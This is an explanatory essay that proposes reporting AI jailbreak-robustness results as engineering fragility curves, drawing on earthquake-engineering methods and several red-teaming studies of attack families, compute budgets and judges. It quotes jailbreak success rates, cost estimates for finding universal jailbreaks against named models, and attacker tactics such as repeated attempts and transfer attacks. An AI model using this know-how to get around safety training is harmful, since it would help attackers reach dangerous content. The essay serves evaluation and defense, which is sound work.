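# Reporting AI Safety Failures as Fragility Curves

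## What a fragility curve is and what AI safety tests report now

A fragility curve gives the probability that a system fails at each intensity of load. Structural engineers draw them for buildings, bridges, dams and levees. The horizontal axis shows the intensity of the load, such as how hard the ground shakes or how high the water stands, and the vertical axis shows the probability of failure. The curve is near zero for weak loads and rises towards one as the load grows.

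Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also stress-test their systems by exposing a model to attacks, workplace pressure or unfamiliar inputs and counting how often it misbehaves. They report most results as single percentages, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. The same kind of test could produce a curve if testers used attacks of varying strength and recorded the strength of each.

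### Intensity, failure and the lognormal form

A fragility curve requires two definitions. The first is the intensity measure, the quantity on the horizontal axis. In *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis*, Baker (2015) notes that earthquake engineers often use spectral acceleration, roughly the peak acceleration the shaking would cause in a simple oscillator that sways at a chosen rate, but that any measure of ground motion can be used. For a levee, the natural choice is water height.

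The failure criterion, which engineers call a limit state, is the rule that decides whether a trial counts as a failure. *Beyond the Factor of Safety* (Schultz, Gouldby and colleagues, 2010), a report for the US Army Corps of Engineers, defines failure as a structure no longer being able to provide a designated level of service, which can happen without collapse. One building can therefore have several curves. *Fragility Models*, a documentation page for the earthquake-risk software OpenQuake, describes four damage states, from "slight" (minor cracking) to "complete" (at or near collapse), each with its own curve. *Formulating, Fitting and Fusing Fragility Functions (F5)* (Hariri Ardebili and Sattar, 2026), a technical report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the definition of failure and the choice of intensity measure among the decisions that affect the estimated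 curve. Readers need to know both to interpret a failure probability.

Most fragility curves in earthquake engineering have the same mathematical form, the lognormal:

P(failure | x) = Φ( ln(x/θ) / β )

Here x is the intensity. The median capacity θ (theta) is the intensity at which the probability of failure is 50%. The dispersion β (beta) is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the intensity at which failure occurs, and it sets how steep the fragility curve is. Φ (phi) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the share of the area under the bell curve to the left of z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

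An engineer can find a building's capacity against one earthquake by scaling up a recording of that earthquake little by little until the building fails. The capacity is the intensity at that point, and it differs from one earthquake to another. The formula assumes that the logarithms of these capacities follow a bell curve with mean ln θ and standard deviation β, where θ is the median capacity. At intensity x, the building fails under every earthquake against which its capacity is x or less. The share of such earthquakes is the area under the bell curve to the left of ln x, which lies ln(x/θ)/β standard deviations from the mean. Because this distance depends on the ratio of x to θ, half the median capacity and twice the median capacity are equally far from the middle of the curve. Baker calls the lognormal assumption common, and reasonable in a number of cases that researchers have checked,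 but an engineer can use another function instead.

Suppose a building has θ = 1 and β = 0.4. At half the median capacity, ln 0.5 is −0.69, and dividing by 0.4 gives −1.73. About 4% of the area under the bell curve lies to the left of that point, so the building has a 4% chance of failing.

| Intensity x | ln(x/θ)/β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.73 | 4% |
| 0.7 | −0.89 | 19% |
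| 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | 68% |

Raising the intensity by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, makes failure more than four times as likely. Doubling β to 0.8 keeps the median the same but flattens the curve, so the probability of failure becomes 19% at an intensity of 0.5 and 59% at 1.2. For a given median, a larger dispersion means more failures under weak loads and fewer under strong ones. As β approaches zero, the curve becomes a vertical step at θ. Schultz and colleagues consider the step right for brittle systems that engineers understand very well, and the S-shape right for systems that are elastic, complex or poorly understood.

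Toxicologists have long used the same kind of curve to relate the dose of a poison to the share of animals it kills. In their curves, θ corresponds to the median lethal dose. The two fields also share a statistical method, since the lognormal fragility curve is a probit regression on the logarithm of intensity.

### Where the method came from

Fragility curves began in nuclear safety. In *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant*, Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues (1980) set out to estimate how likely an earthquake was to melt the core of the Oyster Creek plant and release radioactivity. They estimated how often the ground at the site shakes at each strength (now called a hazard curve) and the probability that structures, piping and controls fail at each ground acceleration. They then combined the two to get the probability of a failure caused by an earthquake.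 Studies of other plants soon followed, including *Seismic Structural Fragility Investigation for the Zion Nuclear Power Plant* (Wesley and Hashimoto, 1981). Engineers later applied the method to ordinary buildings, bridges and flood defences.

Before that, engineers summed up the safety of a structure in one number, and Schultz and colleagues describe the limits of two such measures. The factor of safety is the load a structure can bear divided by the load it will meet under design conditions. In its usual form, it treats the structure's capacity as known. The reliability index accounts for uncertainty by dividing the average safety margin by the standard deviation of that margin, so engineers can use it to rank designs. But it covers only a single design load, and it can be converted into a true probability of failure only under restrictive assumptions. Risk-based design methods needed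 such probabilities over the whole range of loads, and fragility curves supplied them.

The data for a curve can come from observed damage, simulation or expert judgment. The 2000 paper *Statistical Analysis of Fragility Curves* derives some curves from the damage that bridges suffered in the 1995 Kobe earthquake and others from computer models of structures under shaking. Simulation is by far the most common source in the research literature. Expert judgment is often the last resort, and it can be rough. In a 1991 policy letter, the Army Corps told engineers to pick one water level at which a levee had about a 15% chance of failing and another at which it had about an 85% chance, and to join the two with a straight line. Engineers were supposed to use past performance as a guide, but they did not need hard data. Some studies combine sources. After Hurricane Katrina, a task force built curves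 for the levees and floodwalls of New Orleans from approximate calculations and the failure rates seen in the storm.

AI testers have an advantage over most engineers because they can run thousands of trials on a language model itself, at whatever intensities they choose, without damaging it. Engineers can't repeatedly shake a nuclear plant until it fails, so they shake a model of the plant and hope the model is accurate. But AI testers lack an agreed scale of intensity. Engineers can measure ground acceleration with instruments, in established units, but there are no equivalent instruments or units for the strength of an attack on a language model.

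### Why equal intensities give different outcomes

If the intensity measure captured everything that matters about an earthquake, and the engineer knew the building exactly, every curve would be a step, jumping from 0 to 1 at a single intensity. Real curves slope partly because one number cannot fully describe a ground motion. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can differ in how long they last and how fast the ground moves back and forth, so a tall, flexible building may survive one and fail in the other. Engineers call this record-to-record variability, after the recordings of past earthquakes used in their simulations.

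Kennedy and colleagues separated randomness from lack of knowledge. They wrote a component's capacity as the best estimate of its median multiplied by two random factors, each with its own dispersion. The first factor represents randomness from differences between earthquakes with the same peak acceleration and from variation in the strength of materials. More data would not reduce it. The second represents lack of knowledge, such as incomplete information about the materials or errors from approximate calculation, which further study could reduce. They preferred this to combining both into one probability of failure, because a single figure doesn't show how uncertain it is.

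OpenQuake splits the dispersion differently, into parts for differences between ground motions, differences between nominally similar buildings, and uncertainty about where the threshold of each damage state lies. The parts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. OpenQuake uses 0.30 for the buildings and 0.30 to 0.40 for the thresholds. Suppose the ground motions contribute 0.4, as in the worked curve above. Adding the other two parts at 0.30 each raises the total dispersion to about 0.58, and the probability of failure at half the median capacity rises from 4% to 12%, even though the building is the same.

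In AI testing, the requests and the attacks correspond to the earthquakes. A tester may send a model two harmful requests of equal nominal strength, both disguised by the same technique and allowed the same number of attempts. The model may still refuse one and comply with the other, because the topics differ or because one disguise fits its request better. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that under the same attack, some requests got through on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for such differences by giving every request its own probability of success. It describes the spread of those probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

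A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt in full the next time. Structural simulations normally lack this source of variation, and a simulated building responds the same way each time it goes through the same earthquake recording. A single trial is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a request, and testers have to repeat each request many times to separate this randomness from differences between requests.

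### The terms of AI safety testing

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Jailbreaks that work in the same general way form an attack family. Some families use fixed templates, some have another model rewrite the request, and some use the model's gradients to search for effective text.

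The judge is the person or program that applies the failure criterion to decide whether a response counts as a failure. Its mistakes directly affect the measured failure rate. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which the judge finds that the attack succeeded. It describes the combination of attacker, target model and judge, so changing any of them can change the ASR.

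ASR@N is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests once each and 10 succeed. The ASR, or ASR@1, is 10%. If the tester then makes 50 attempts per request and at least one works on 60 of the 100, ASR@50 is 60%, although neither the model nor the attack has changed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* argues that the rate at a large N is the more faithful measure of risk in practice, since a real attacker can try again.

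The attack success rate (ASR) is a standard result of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons of ASRs or on measurements of low validity.

### What a typical report looks like

Companies often publish the complement of the ASR, the share of attacks that the model refused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, the ASRs are 8.5% and 41%. The update gives no scale of attack strength for these rates.

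OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer document published two days later, gives more detail on how the company tests. (A system card is the safety report that a developer issues with a model.) For its static jailbreak test, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of attack prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics, and it reports one refusal rate per set, with a 95% confidence interval. The test covers the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in use. Other models wrote the prompts, under instructions to jailbreak OpenAI's past models, and OpenAI says that this lowers the past models' scores. Similarly, if an engineer tested a new building with ground motions that had already brought down the firm's earlier buildings, the new building may well be stronger, but the comparison would exaggerate by how much. Half of the prompts came from an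 attacker that was not used to produce training data, which guards against overrating a model that has only learned to resist attacks it has seen before.

System cards also report over-refusal, the rate at which a model turns down harmless requests. Without it, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 model kept high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests, and that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model.

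All these figures resemble the reliability index more than the fragility curve. They can rank models under one set of test conditions. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its benchmark of challenging conversations do not represent ordinary traffic, because it built the benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly. It also advises against comparing scores directly with those from earlier cards, since policies, graders and data sets change over time.

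One test in the Astra card already provides the data for a fragility curve. Automated attackers converse with the model and adjust their strategy to its answers, and OpenAI plots the model's success rate against the number of attempts allowed. The model fails if it gives harmful help even once, so a model that withstands nine attempts and gives harmful help on the tenth has failed at ten attempts. Subtracting each success rate from one gives the probability of at least one failure within n attempts, which is a fragility curve with the number of attempts as its intensity measure.

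## When a single failure rate misleads

A single failure rate is one point on a fragility curve. Two models can change places between one point and another, so the choice of test conditions can decide which of them looks safer. In the lognormal form this happens whenever the two curves have different dispersions. The curves of models A and B then cross exactly once, at the intensity x for which

ln x = (β_B ln θ_A − β_A ln θ_B) / (β_B − β_A)

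Suppose that, on some scale of attack strength, model A has a median capacity of 10 and a dispersion of 0.5, while model B has a median capacity of 20 and a dispersion of 1.5. Their fragility curves cross at about 7.

| Attack strength | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 7 | 24% | 24% |
| 20 | 92% | 50% |

A tester who used only weak attacks would report that B fails about 100 times as often as A, while one who used strong attacks would call B the safer model, and both would have measured correctly. Comparing median capacities can also mislead, because B's is twice as high as A's even though B fails more often against every attack below 7.

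### Ten models under three attacks

Real models can behave like this too. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeed as the attacker uses more computation. They tested ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used three attack families: fixed templates, rewriting by another model that sees the target's replies, and gradient search, which needs access to a model's parameters. Each attack could make up to 10 attempts per harmful request. The requests came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). Another language model judged the results, and the team ran every configuration with 10 random seeds.

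The number of attempts is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses, because one attempt by gradient search runs the target model more than a hundred times. The team therefore counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs for each token, or piece of a word, that it processes. The count includes FLOPs used by the target, the attacking model, any gradient calculations and the judge. For each limit on attempts, the team calculated the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded and the average FLOPs used per request. They plotted the share against the average and called the result a risk-compute curve.

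The paper summarizes each curve with two numbers. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests, much like a median capacity. If the attack doesn't reach half within 10 attempts, the paper records this value as infinite. Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the compute at its right-hand end. This gives an average failure rate, which has no unit. However, the paper lists the values as risk per trillion FLOPs (TFLOPs), which implies a second division by compute.

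The most telling comparison is between Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. These are the HarmBench results, with the ASR after 10 attempts:

| Attack family | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, SafeRL | Compute to 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | Compute to 50% risk, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.86 | 0.83 | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs |
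| Rewriting | 0.98 | 0.75 | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs |
| Gradient search | 0.36 | 0.67 | not reached | 189.0 TFLOPs |

Under templates, the two ASRs are almost the same, and on JailbreakBench they swap order (0.83 and 0.84), but the curves still differ. The safety-trained model's curve is lower at every level of compute, and an attacker needs 16% more compute to succeed on half the requests, or 21% more on JailbreakBench. The training delays attackers modestly, and this effect has almost disappeared by the tenth attempt.

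Under rewriting, the curves cross. Qwen3-4B is more robust when the attacker puts in little effort, and the safety-trained version is more robust when the attacker puts in more. A reader who saw only the ASRs after 10 attempts, 0.98 for Qwen3-4B and 0.75 for the safety-trained version, would conclude that safety training helped against every attacker, when it made the model less robust to low-effort attackers.

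Under gradient search, the safety-trained model is worse at every level of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to its training on attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that gradient search produces, but they did not test that explanation. A tester could notice this reversal from two ASRs per attack family, without a curve. Only the crossing under rewriting requires measurements at several budgets.

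Curves also changed the overall rankings very little. Among the nine models the team attacked directly, ranking by ASR after 10 attempts gives almost the same order as ranking by average efficiency. The rank correlation, calculated from the HarmBench results, is 0.96 or 0.97 for each attack family, where 1 would mean identical order. The study therefore supports reporting curves more for their shape than for how they rank models.

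The tenth model, Qwen3-8B, shows why the shape of the curve matters. The team developed gradient-search attacks on a much smaller model and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, as an attacker might do with a closed commercial model. The ASR was 0.15. The curve rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further steps of the same attack added almost nothing, at least up to the limit of 10. A curve that was still climbing at the last step could have produced the same ASR and would have been much more worrying.

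A curve can also be too coarse, because it averages over requests. For template attacks on the safety-trained Qwen model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk was about five times as high for harassment and bullying, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest. For cybercrime and illegal activities, average efficiency was higher against the safety-trained model than against the original, meaning that each unit of compute raised the risk more.

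### Average compute is an outcome

The experimenter sets a proper intensity measure, and the outcome doesn't affect it. In a simulated earthquake, for example, an engineer chooses the ground acceleration beforehand, and the building's collapse doesn't change it. *Risk Under Pressure* instead puts average compute on the horizontal axis. Average compute is partly a result of the test, because each trial stops when the model first fails and early failures therefore use less compute.

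A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose every attempt costs one unit and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. With a budget of n attempts, the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker makes a second attempt only if the first one did not work, and so on, so the average number of attempts is

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p

Average compute equals the probability of failure divided by p. Plotting the probability of failure against average compute therefore gives a straight line with slope p, even though each extra attempt adds less to the probability of failure than the one before.

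If p is 0.5 and the budget is 10 attempts, the model fails 99.9% of the time and the attack uses an average of 2.0 units of compute. An attacker limited to two attempts succeeds 75% of the time, but a reader could easily conclude from the average that 2 units will break this model almost every time. On a sturdier model with p = 0.1, a budget of two attempts uses an average of 1.9 units and succeeds 19% of the time. Comparing the two models at an average of about 2 units therefore compares a budget of ten attempts on the weaker model with a budget of two on the sturdier one.

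The stopping rule alone cannot explain why the Qwen curves cross under rewriting. Suppose each attempt used the same compute on both models, and Qwen3-4B failed at least as often as the safety-trained version at every budget. Qwen3-4B's trials would then have stopped earlier and used less compute, so its curve would have been higher throughout. Therefore, either the safety-trained model failed more often in the first few attempts, or each attempt on it used less compute, for instance because it wrote shorter replies.

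Compute also depends on the size of the target. In the Qwen2.5 series, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute to 50% risk under gradient search from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs, a factor of 20. Most of the increase comes from running a bigger model, since the compute for each step of gradient search grows almost in proportion to the size of the target, and the larger model is about 15 times the size of the smaller one. Ehghaghi and colleagues take the increase as a sign that larger models resist such attacks better. Some of it is real resistance, since the ASR after 10 attempts fell from 0.99 to 0.73 under gradient search, though only from 0.99 to 0.94 under templates.

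Testers can avoid the stopping problem by putting the permitted budget on the axis. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven attacks the same maximum number of calls to the target model and plotted the ASR at each maximum up to 100. It separately reports the average number of calls actually used. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) also recommends matched budgets, after finding that two attacks swapped ranks when both were limited to five responses per request. Testers who record every step, as Ehghaghi and colleagues did, can draw this kind of plot without new trials.

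### Rankings that depend on the attack family

Three attack families are few, and the models in *Risk Under Pressure* are small. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They had AI agents turn 30 published attacks into working code, then ran every attack on the same ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. Under the original papers' conditions, the reproduced attacks scored an average of 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, though individual attacks differed by as much as 20 points.

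Their results contain a clear reversal between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the later GPT-5.1:

| Attack family | Mean ASR, GPT-4 | Mean ASR, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling many variants of a prompt | 45.0% | 50.9% |
| Adapting the prompt to the model's replies | 71.5% | 26.8% |

GPT-5.1 is far more robust than GPT-4 against attacks that adapt, but slightly less robust against attacks that sample. Its attack success rate (ASR) averages 29.5% across all 30 attacks, but six attacks never succeeded and one succeeded on 94% of requests. A low average can mislead even more. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean ASR of only 9%, and half the attacks never succeeded, but one attack reached 82%. The mean matters little to an attacker who can search for that attack.

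The family averages cover only five attacks that sample and six that adapt, so a small gap, such as the one between 45.0% and 50.9%, could vanish with a different selection. Each attack also ran with the settings from its own paper, so differences between families partly reflect differences in effort. In their slides for a 2026 conference, Fang and colleagues treat cost as background and leave comparing attacks under fixed budgets to future work. They conclude that a model has a profile of vulnerabilities rather than one robustness score that holds for every attack.

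That conclusion is as much a reason to avoid a single curve as to avoid a single score. If a tester pooled all 30 attacks into one curve for GPT-5.1, the curve would describe neither the attacks that always fail nor the one that nearly always works. Engineers draw separate earthquake and flood curves for a building, and AI testers likewise need at least one curve per attack family.

Single scores also can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tested four open-weight models. Without any attack, and with each model always choosing its most likely next token, all four had an ASR of 0%. When the team tried 18 templates and sampled many answers to each, three of the four had an ASR of 100%, so neither test could tell those three apart.

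The team then estimated the probability of a harmful answer directly. For each prompt, they followed up to two likely choices at each of the first eight tokens, had a judge label the resulting beginnings, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. With no attack, the probability was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B. Under the most effective of the 18 templates, it was 0.782 for Mistral and 0.907 for Qwen. Mistral was therefore weaker than Qwen without an attack but stronger under templates. The estimates cover only eight tokens and agreed only moderately with the results of sampling full answers (rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73). Still, the two models differ by a factor of about 50 without an attack, and this difference does not appear in the ordinary ASR.

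### When one number is enough

A single rate is enough if every attacker has the same known budget, but this condition rarely holds. If a provider closed an account after five suspicious requests and nobody could open a second one, ASR@5 would describe the risk from repeated requests, and the rest of the curve would cover attacks that cannot happen. In practice, people open new accounts, and they can practise on a downloaded model, as Ehghaghi and colleagues did when they used a smaller model to attack Qwen3-8B.

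A single failure rate also ranks models correctly if their curves do not cross. Among the trained versions of Tulu 3, an open model series with a published version for each stage of training, the earliest was the most robust under all three attack families, and the ASR after 10 attempts was enough to show that later stages made the model easier to break. But a tester can't know whether two curves cross without measuring at more than one intensity. If both curves are lognormal, they cross at most once, so comparing the models near each end of the range that matters is enough. If the same model is more robust at both ends by more than the sampling error, it is also more robust in between.

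Some researchers report a single number that accounts for the attacker's budget. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget spent per request by the ASR, which gives the expected budget needed for one successful jailbreak. This is useful for estimating the total budget an attack needs, but it can give very different models the same score. For example, two models might each be tested with a limit of 10 attempts per request. On model C, half the requests succeed on the first attempt and the others never do. The attacker makes 5.5 attempts per request on average and succeeds half the time, so each success takes 11 attempts. On model D, every request fails for nine attempts and 91% succeed on the tenth, so each success also takes about 11 attempts. Model C is more dangerous if attackers try only once, but model D is more dangerous if they try ten times.

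*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives a success less credit the more steps it took. In its experiments, a success that used the whole step budget still counted for 0.8, so the ordinary attack success rate largely determines the score. A larger discount would give more weight to effort, but whoever chose it would be making an assumption about how patient attackers are, whereas a curve lets readers apply their own.

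### The costs of reporting curves

Curves usually need more trials than single scores, but a curve over the number of attempts needs almost no extra testing. If a tester already allows 10 attempts and records when each attack first succeeds, the same run also gives the failure rate for every smaller number of attempts. At the running times that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, running all three attacks on one model with 10 seeds each would take 40 to 120 hours on a single graphics processor, most of it for gradient search.

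Other scales require more trials, because each level of intensity needs its own stripe. Suppose a tester can run 1,000 independent trials. If they all run at one intensity and the failure rate is about 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Splitting them evenly over five intensities leaves 200 trials at each and raises the standard error to 3.5 points at the same failure rate. Fitting a curve recovers some of the lost precision, because every stripe helps to estimate the same median capacity and dispersion, but only if the curve has the right shape.

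Testing more attacks also raises the cost. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 jailbreak variants and 360 harmful requests on weapons and cyberattacks. They judged it too expensive to run every combination on four models, so they screened the variants on small samples and ran the full set of requests only with those that did well. This is a sensible way to find strong attacks, but it is less suited to estimating a fragility curve, which needs results at the intensities where attacks mostly fail.

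A more serious objection is that attackers could use a curve over cost as a price list. Something close to such a list is already public. Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas. Random search with their toolkit cost about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models. They warn that terrorists who can't get help from one model could look for another that helps, and a table of prices would make that search easier.

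Ordinary attack success rates already rank models by weakness, so attackers don't need a fragility curve to find the weakest. The prices on a curve also depend on the toolkit and who uses it. For Grok 4.5, combinations chosen by an experienced tester produced 385 universal jailbreaks among 500 variants, compared with 63 among 1,000 random variants. Customers and regulators need the same comparison that attackers might exploit, and a published price of $58 gives a company a strong reason to make its model more expensive to jailbreak.

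These replies do not fully answer the objection. A curve contains information that a single score lacks, including the point beyond which more effort stops helping an attacker, and unskilled attackers benefit most from being given that information. For the most dangerous topics, developers could publish a curve only after fixing the weaknesses it reveals, or give the full version to regulators and outside evaluators and publish a coarser one. Under either arrangement, they could still publish curves for harassment or fraud in an ordinary system card.

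### Precedents

Researchers who test image classifiers have drawn similar curves for years. They let an attacker change each pixel by at most a set amount, usually written ε (epsilon), and plot the classifier's accuracy against ε. One minus the accuracy is the probability of failure, so this is a fragility curve with ε as its intensity measure. The tester sets ε exactly and in advance. The curve can also expose a weak attack. An attacker who can change every pixel completely can turn any picture into any other, so accuracy must collapse once ε is large enough. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is probably weak, and the result is not evidence that the classifier is robust. Text has no comparable measure of distance, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request while a complete rewording can preserve it.

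For language models, the nearest precedents come from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for something to happen. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful prompts to three small models, repeating each prompt unchanged until the model complied or had resisted ten times. The survival curve shows the share of prompts that a model still resists after a given number of attempts, and one minus that share is the probability of failure. This probability was 43% after five attempts and 52% after ten for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, compared with 8% and 10% for Meta's Llama 3.2. Survival analysis treats a prompt that never worked as one that would need more than ten attempts, which is more accurate than calling the model immune to it. Topol's curves are step functions drawn directly from the data, not fitted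 to a formula, so they have no dispersion to report and do not extend past the tenth attempt.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits an accelerated failure time model to the number of conversation turns before a language model contradicts itself. The lognormal version of such a model has the same form as a lognormal fragility curve, but the study's preferred model uses a Weibull distribution instead. The study also counts inconsistent answers as failures, and these need not be unsafe.

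*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) finds that, for a given target model, the attack success rate follows an S-shaped curve as the attacker becomes more capable relative to the target. This capability gap serves as the intensity measure. From the curve, the study forecasts that human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will succeed less and less often as models improve.

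As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted an engineering fragility function, with a median capacity and a dispersion, to a language model's safety failures. It is therefore unclear whether the lognormal form suits these failures.

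## Deciding what counts as failure and correcting for the judge

Before drawing a fragility curve, a tester has to decide which outcomes count as failures. Engineers often draw several curves for one building, because a cracked wall and a collapse are both failures but have very different consequences.

### Graded damage states

OpenQuake assigns damage states by a building's interstorey drift ratio, which is the sideways movement of one storey relative to the storey below, divided by the storey's height. Slight damage begins when the structure first yields, or bends permanently, and complete damage begins at the limit of its capacity. The thresholds for moderate and extensive damage lie one third and two thirds of the way between those points. In the US Geological Survey guide *Selecting Model Building Type and Code Era*, the lowest damage category for a small wooden house includes small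 plaster cracks at the corners of doors and windows, so a 60% chance of "damage" could mean a 60% chance of such cracks.

Each curve gives the probability that the building reaches a certain damage state or a worse one. Subtracting the curve for extensive damage from the curve for moderate damage gives the probability that the damage is moderate and no worse. That probability can't be negative, so the extensive curve must never rise above the moderate one. This rule against crossing applies only to damage curves for the same building.

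Engineers can break this rule by accident if they fit a separate lognormal curve to each state. Suppose the curve for moderate damage has a median capacity of 1 and a dispersion of 0.4, while the curve for extensive damage has a median of 1.5 and a dispersion of 0.8. At an intensity of 0.3, the building has a 0.1% chance of at least moderate damage and a 2.2% chance of at least extensive damage, which is impossible. The two curves cross at an intensity of 0.67, and the same error occurs at every intensity below that.

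Giving all the damage states the same dispersion keeps the curves from crossing, but the data may not support it. In *Extended and Generalized Fragility Functions*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou instead use the softmax function, which turns a set of scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The engineer fits the probability of each state at each intensity, then adds the probabilities of a state and all the worse ones. The total for moderate damage includes a positive term that the total for extensive damage doesn't, so it is always larger. *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control for Deteriorating Civil Infrastructure* (2026) extends this method to structures already damaged by age or earlier earthquakes.

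### Levels of failure for a language model

A similar scale for AI could have three levels:

| Level | What happens | Example: a request for help with invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | The model gives some relevant help, with gaps or heavy caveats | It outlines how such frauds usually work |
| Usable harmful content | The help is specific and correct enough to use | It writes a convincing false invoice |
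| Harmful action completed | The model, working as an agent, carries out the task | It sends the invoice from a connected account |

The choice of level can change a result greatly. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into less common languages and scored three models' answers in several ways. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 96.0%. The ASR was 2.7% when a language model judged the answers and also scored how specific and convincing they were. Translation ranked first of eight attacks by the first method and last by the second. The team read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

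Existing scales cover parts of the table. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people grade responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted any response scoring 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful. The graders judged whether the model was willing to help, so malicious code counted even if it wouldn't run. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring instructions give higher scores to specific and convincing answers, which can still be wrong. To establish that content is usable, a tester would need to have an expert read it or, for code, run it somewhere safe.

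*SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, covers completed actions. It separates agents that refuse a harmful task at once, those that start and then refuse, those that try and fail, and those that succeed. Whether an agent fails or succeeds depends on its skill as well as its safety training. If a new model attempts harmful tasks as often as its predecessor but is more competent, its curve for completed actions will be higher while its curve for attempts stays the same. A report needs both curves to show that the model completes more harmful tasks without attempting more.

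As with buildings, the AI curves must not cross. The simplest safeguard is to have one judge assign each response the worst level it reaches. Using separate judges for separate levels can produce impossible results. A response that gives useful harmful help is by definition not a refusal, so such responses can't be more common than non-refusals. But when Nguyen and colleagues used persuasion attacks on the model Vicuna-7B, keyword matching found a non-refusal for 92% of requests, while the language-model judge found harmful help for 100%. Some answers probably contained a refusal phrase but still gave harmful help.

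Some responses don't belong on any level because the model did not understand the request. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) records these as comprehension failures, separate from safe responses. The distinction matters for attacks that disguise a request, because a heavy enough disguise prevents the model from understanding it. The failure rate may then fall as the disguise gets heavier, even though a more capable model that understands the request may fail. Automated judging of this distinction is also unreliable. In an extra sample of 25 responses that targeted these two categories, a human annotator agreed with the automated label only 60% of the time.

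Refusing a harmless request is also a failure, but it needs a separate curve because testers measure it on different requests, and fixing one kind of failure often worsens the other. If a tester combined the two rates, a developer could improve the combined rate by making the model refuse more of everything. A natural way to measure intensity for over-refusal is by how closely a harmless request resembles a harmful one. Testers can also disguise harmless requests in the same ways as attacks. A model that refused everything in a less common language would look robust against translation but be useless to people who speak that language.

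### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. The doctors who run a trial want to know how the drug would work for patients in general, and the patients they enrolled are only a sample. Similarly, an ASR estimates an underlying probability of success, which the paper calls α (alpha). Three choices define α:

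- the success criteria, which settle exactly which responses count as undesirable
- the distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests of interest and how common each one is
- the conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge, access and number of attempts.

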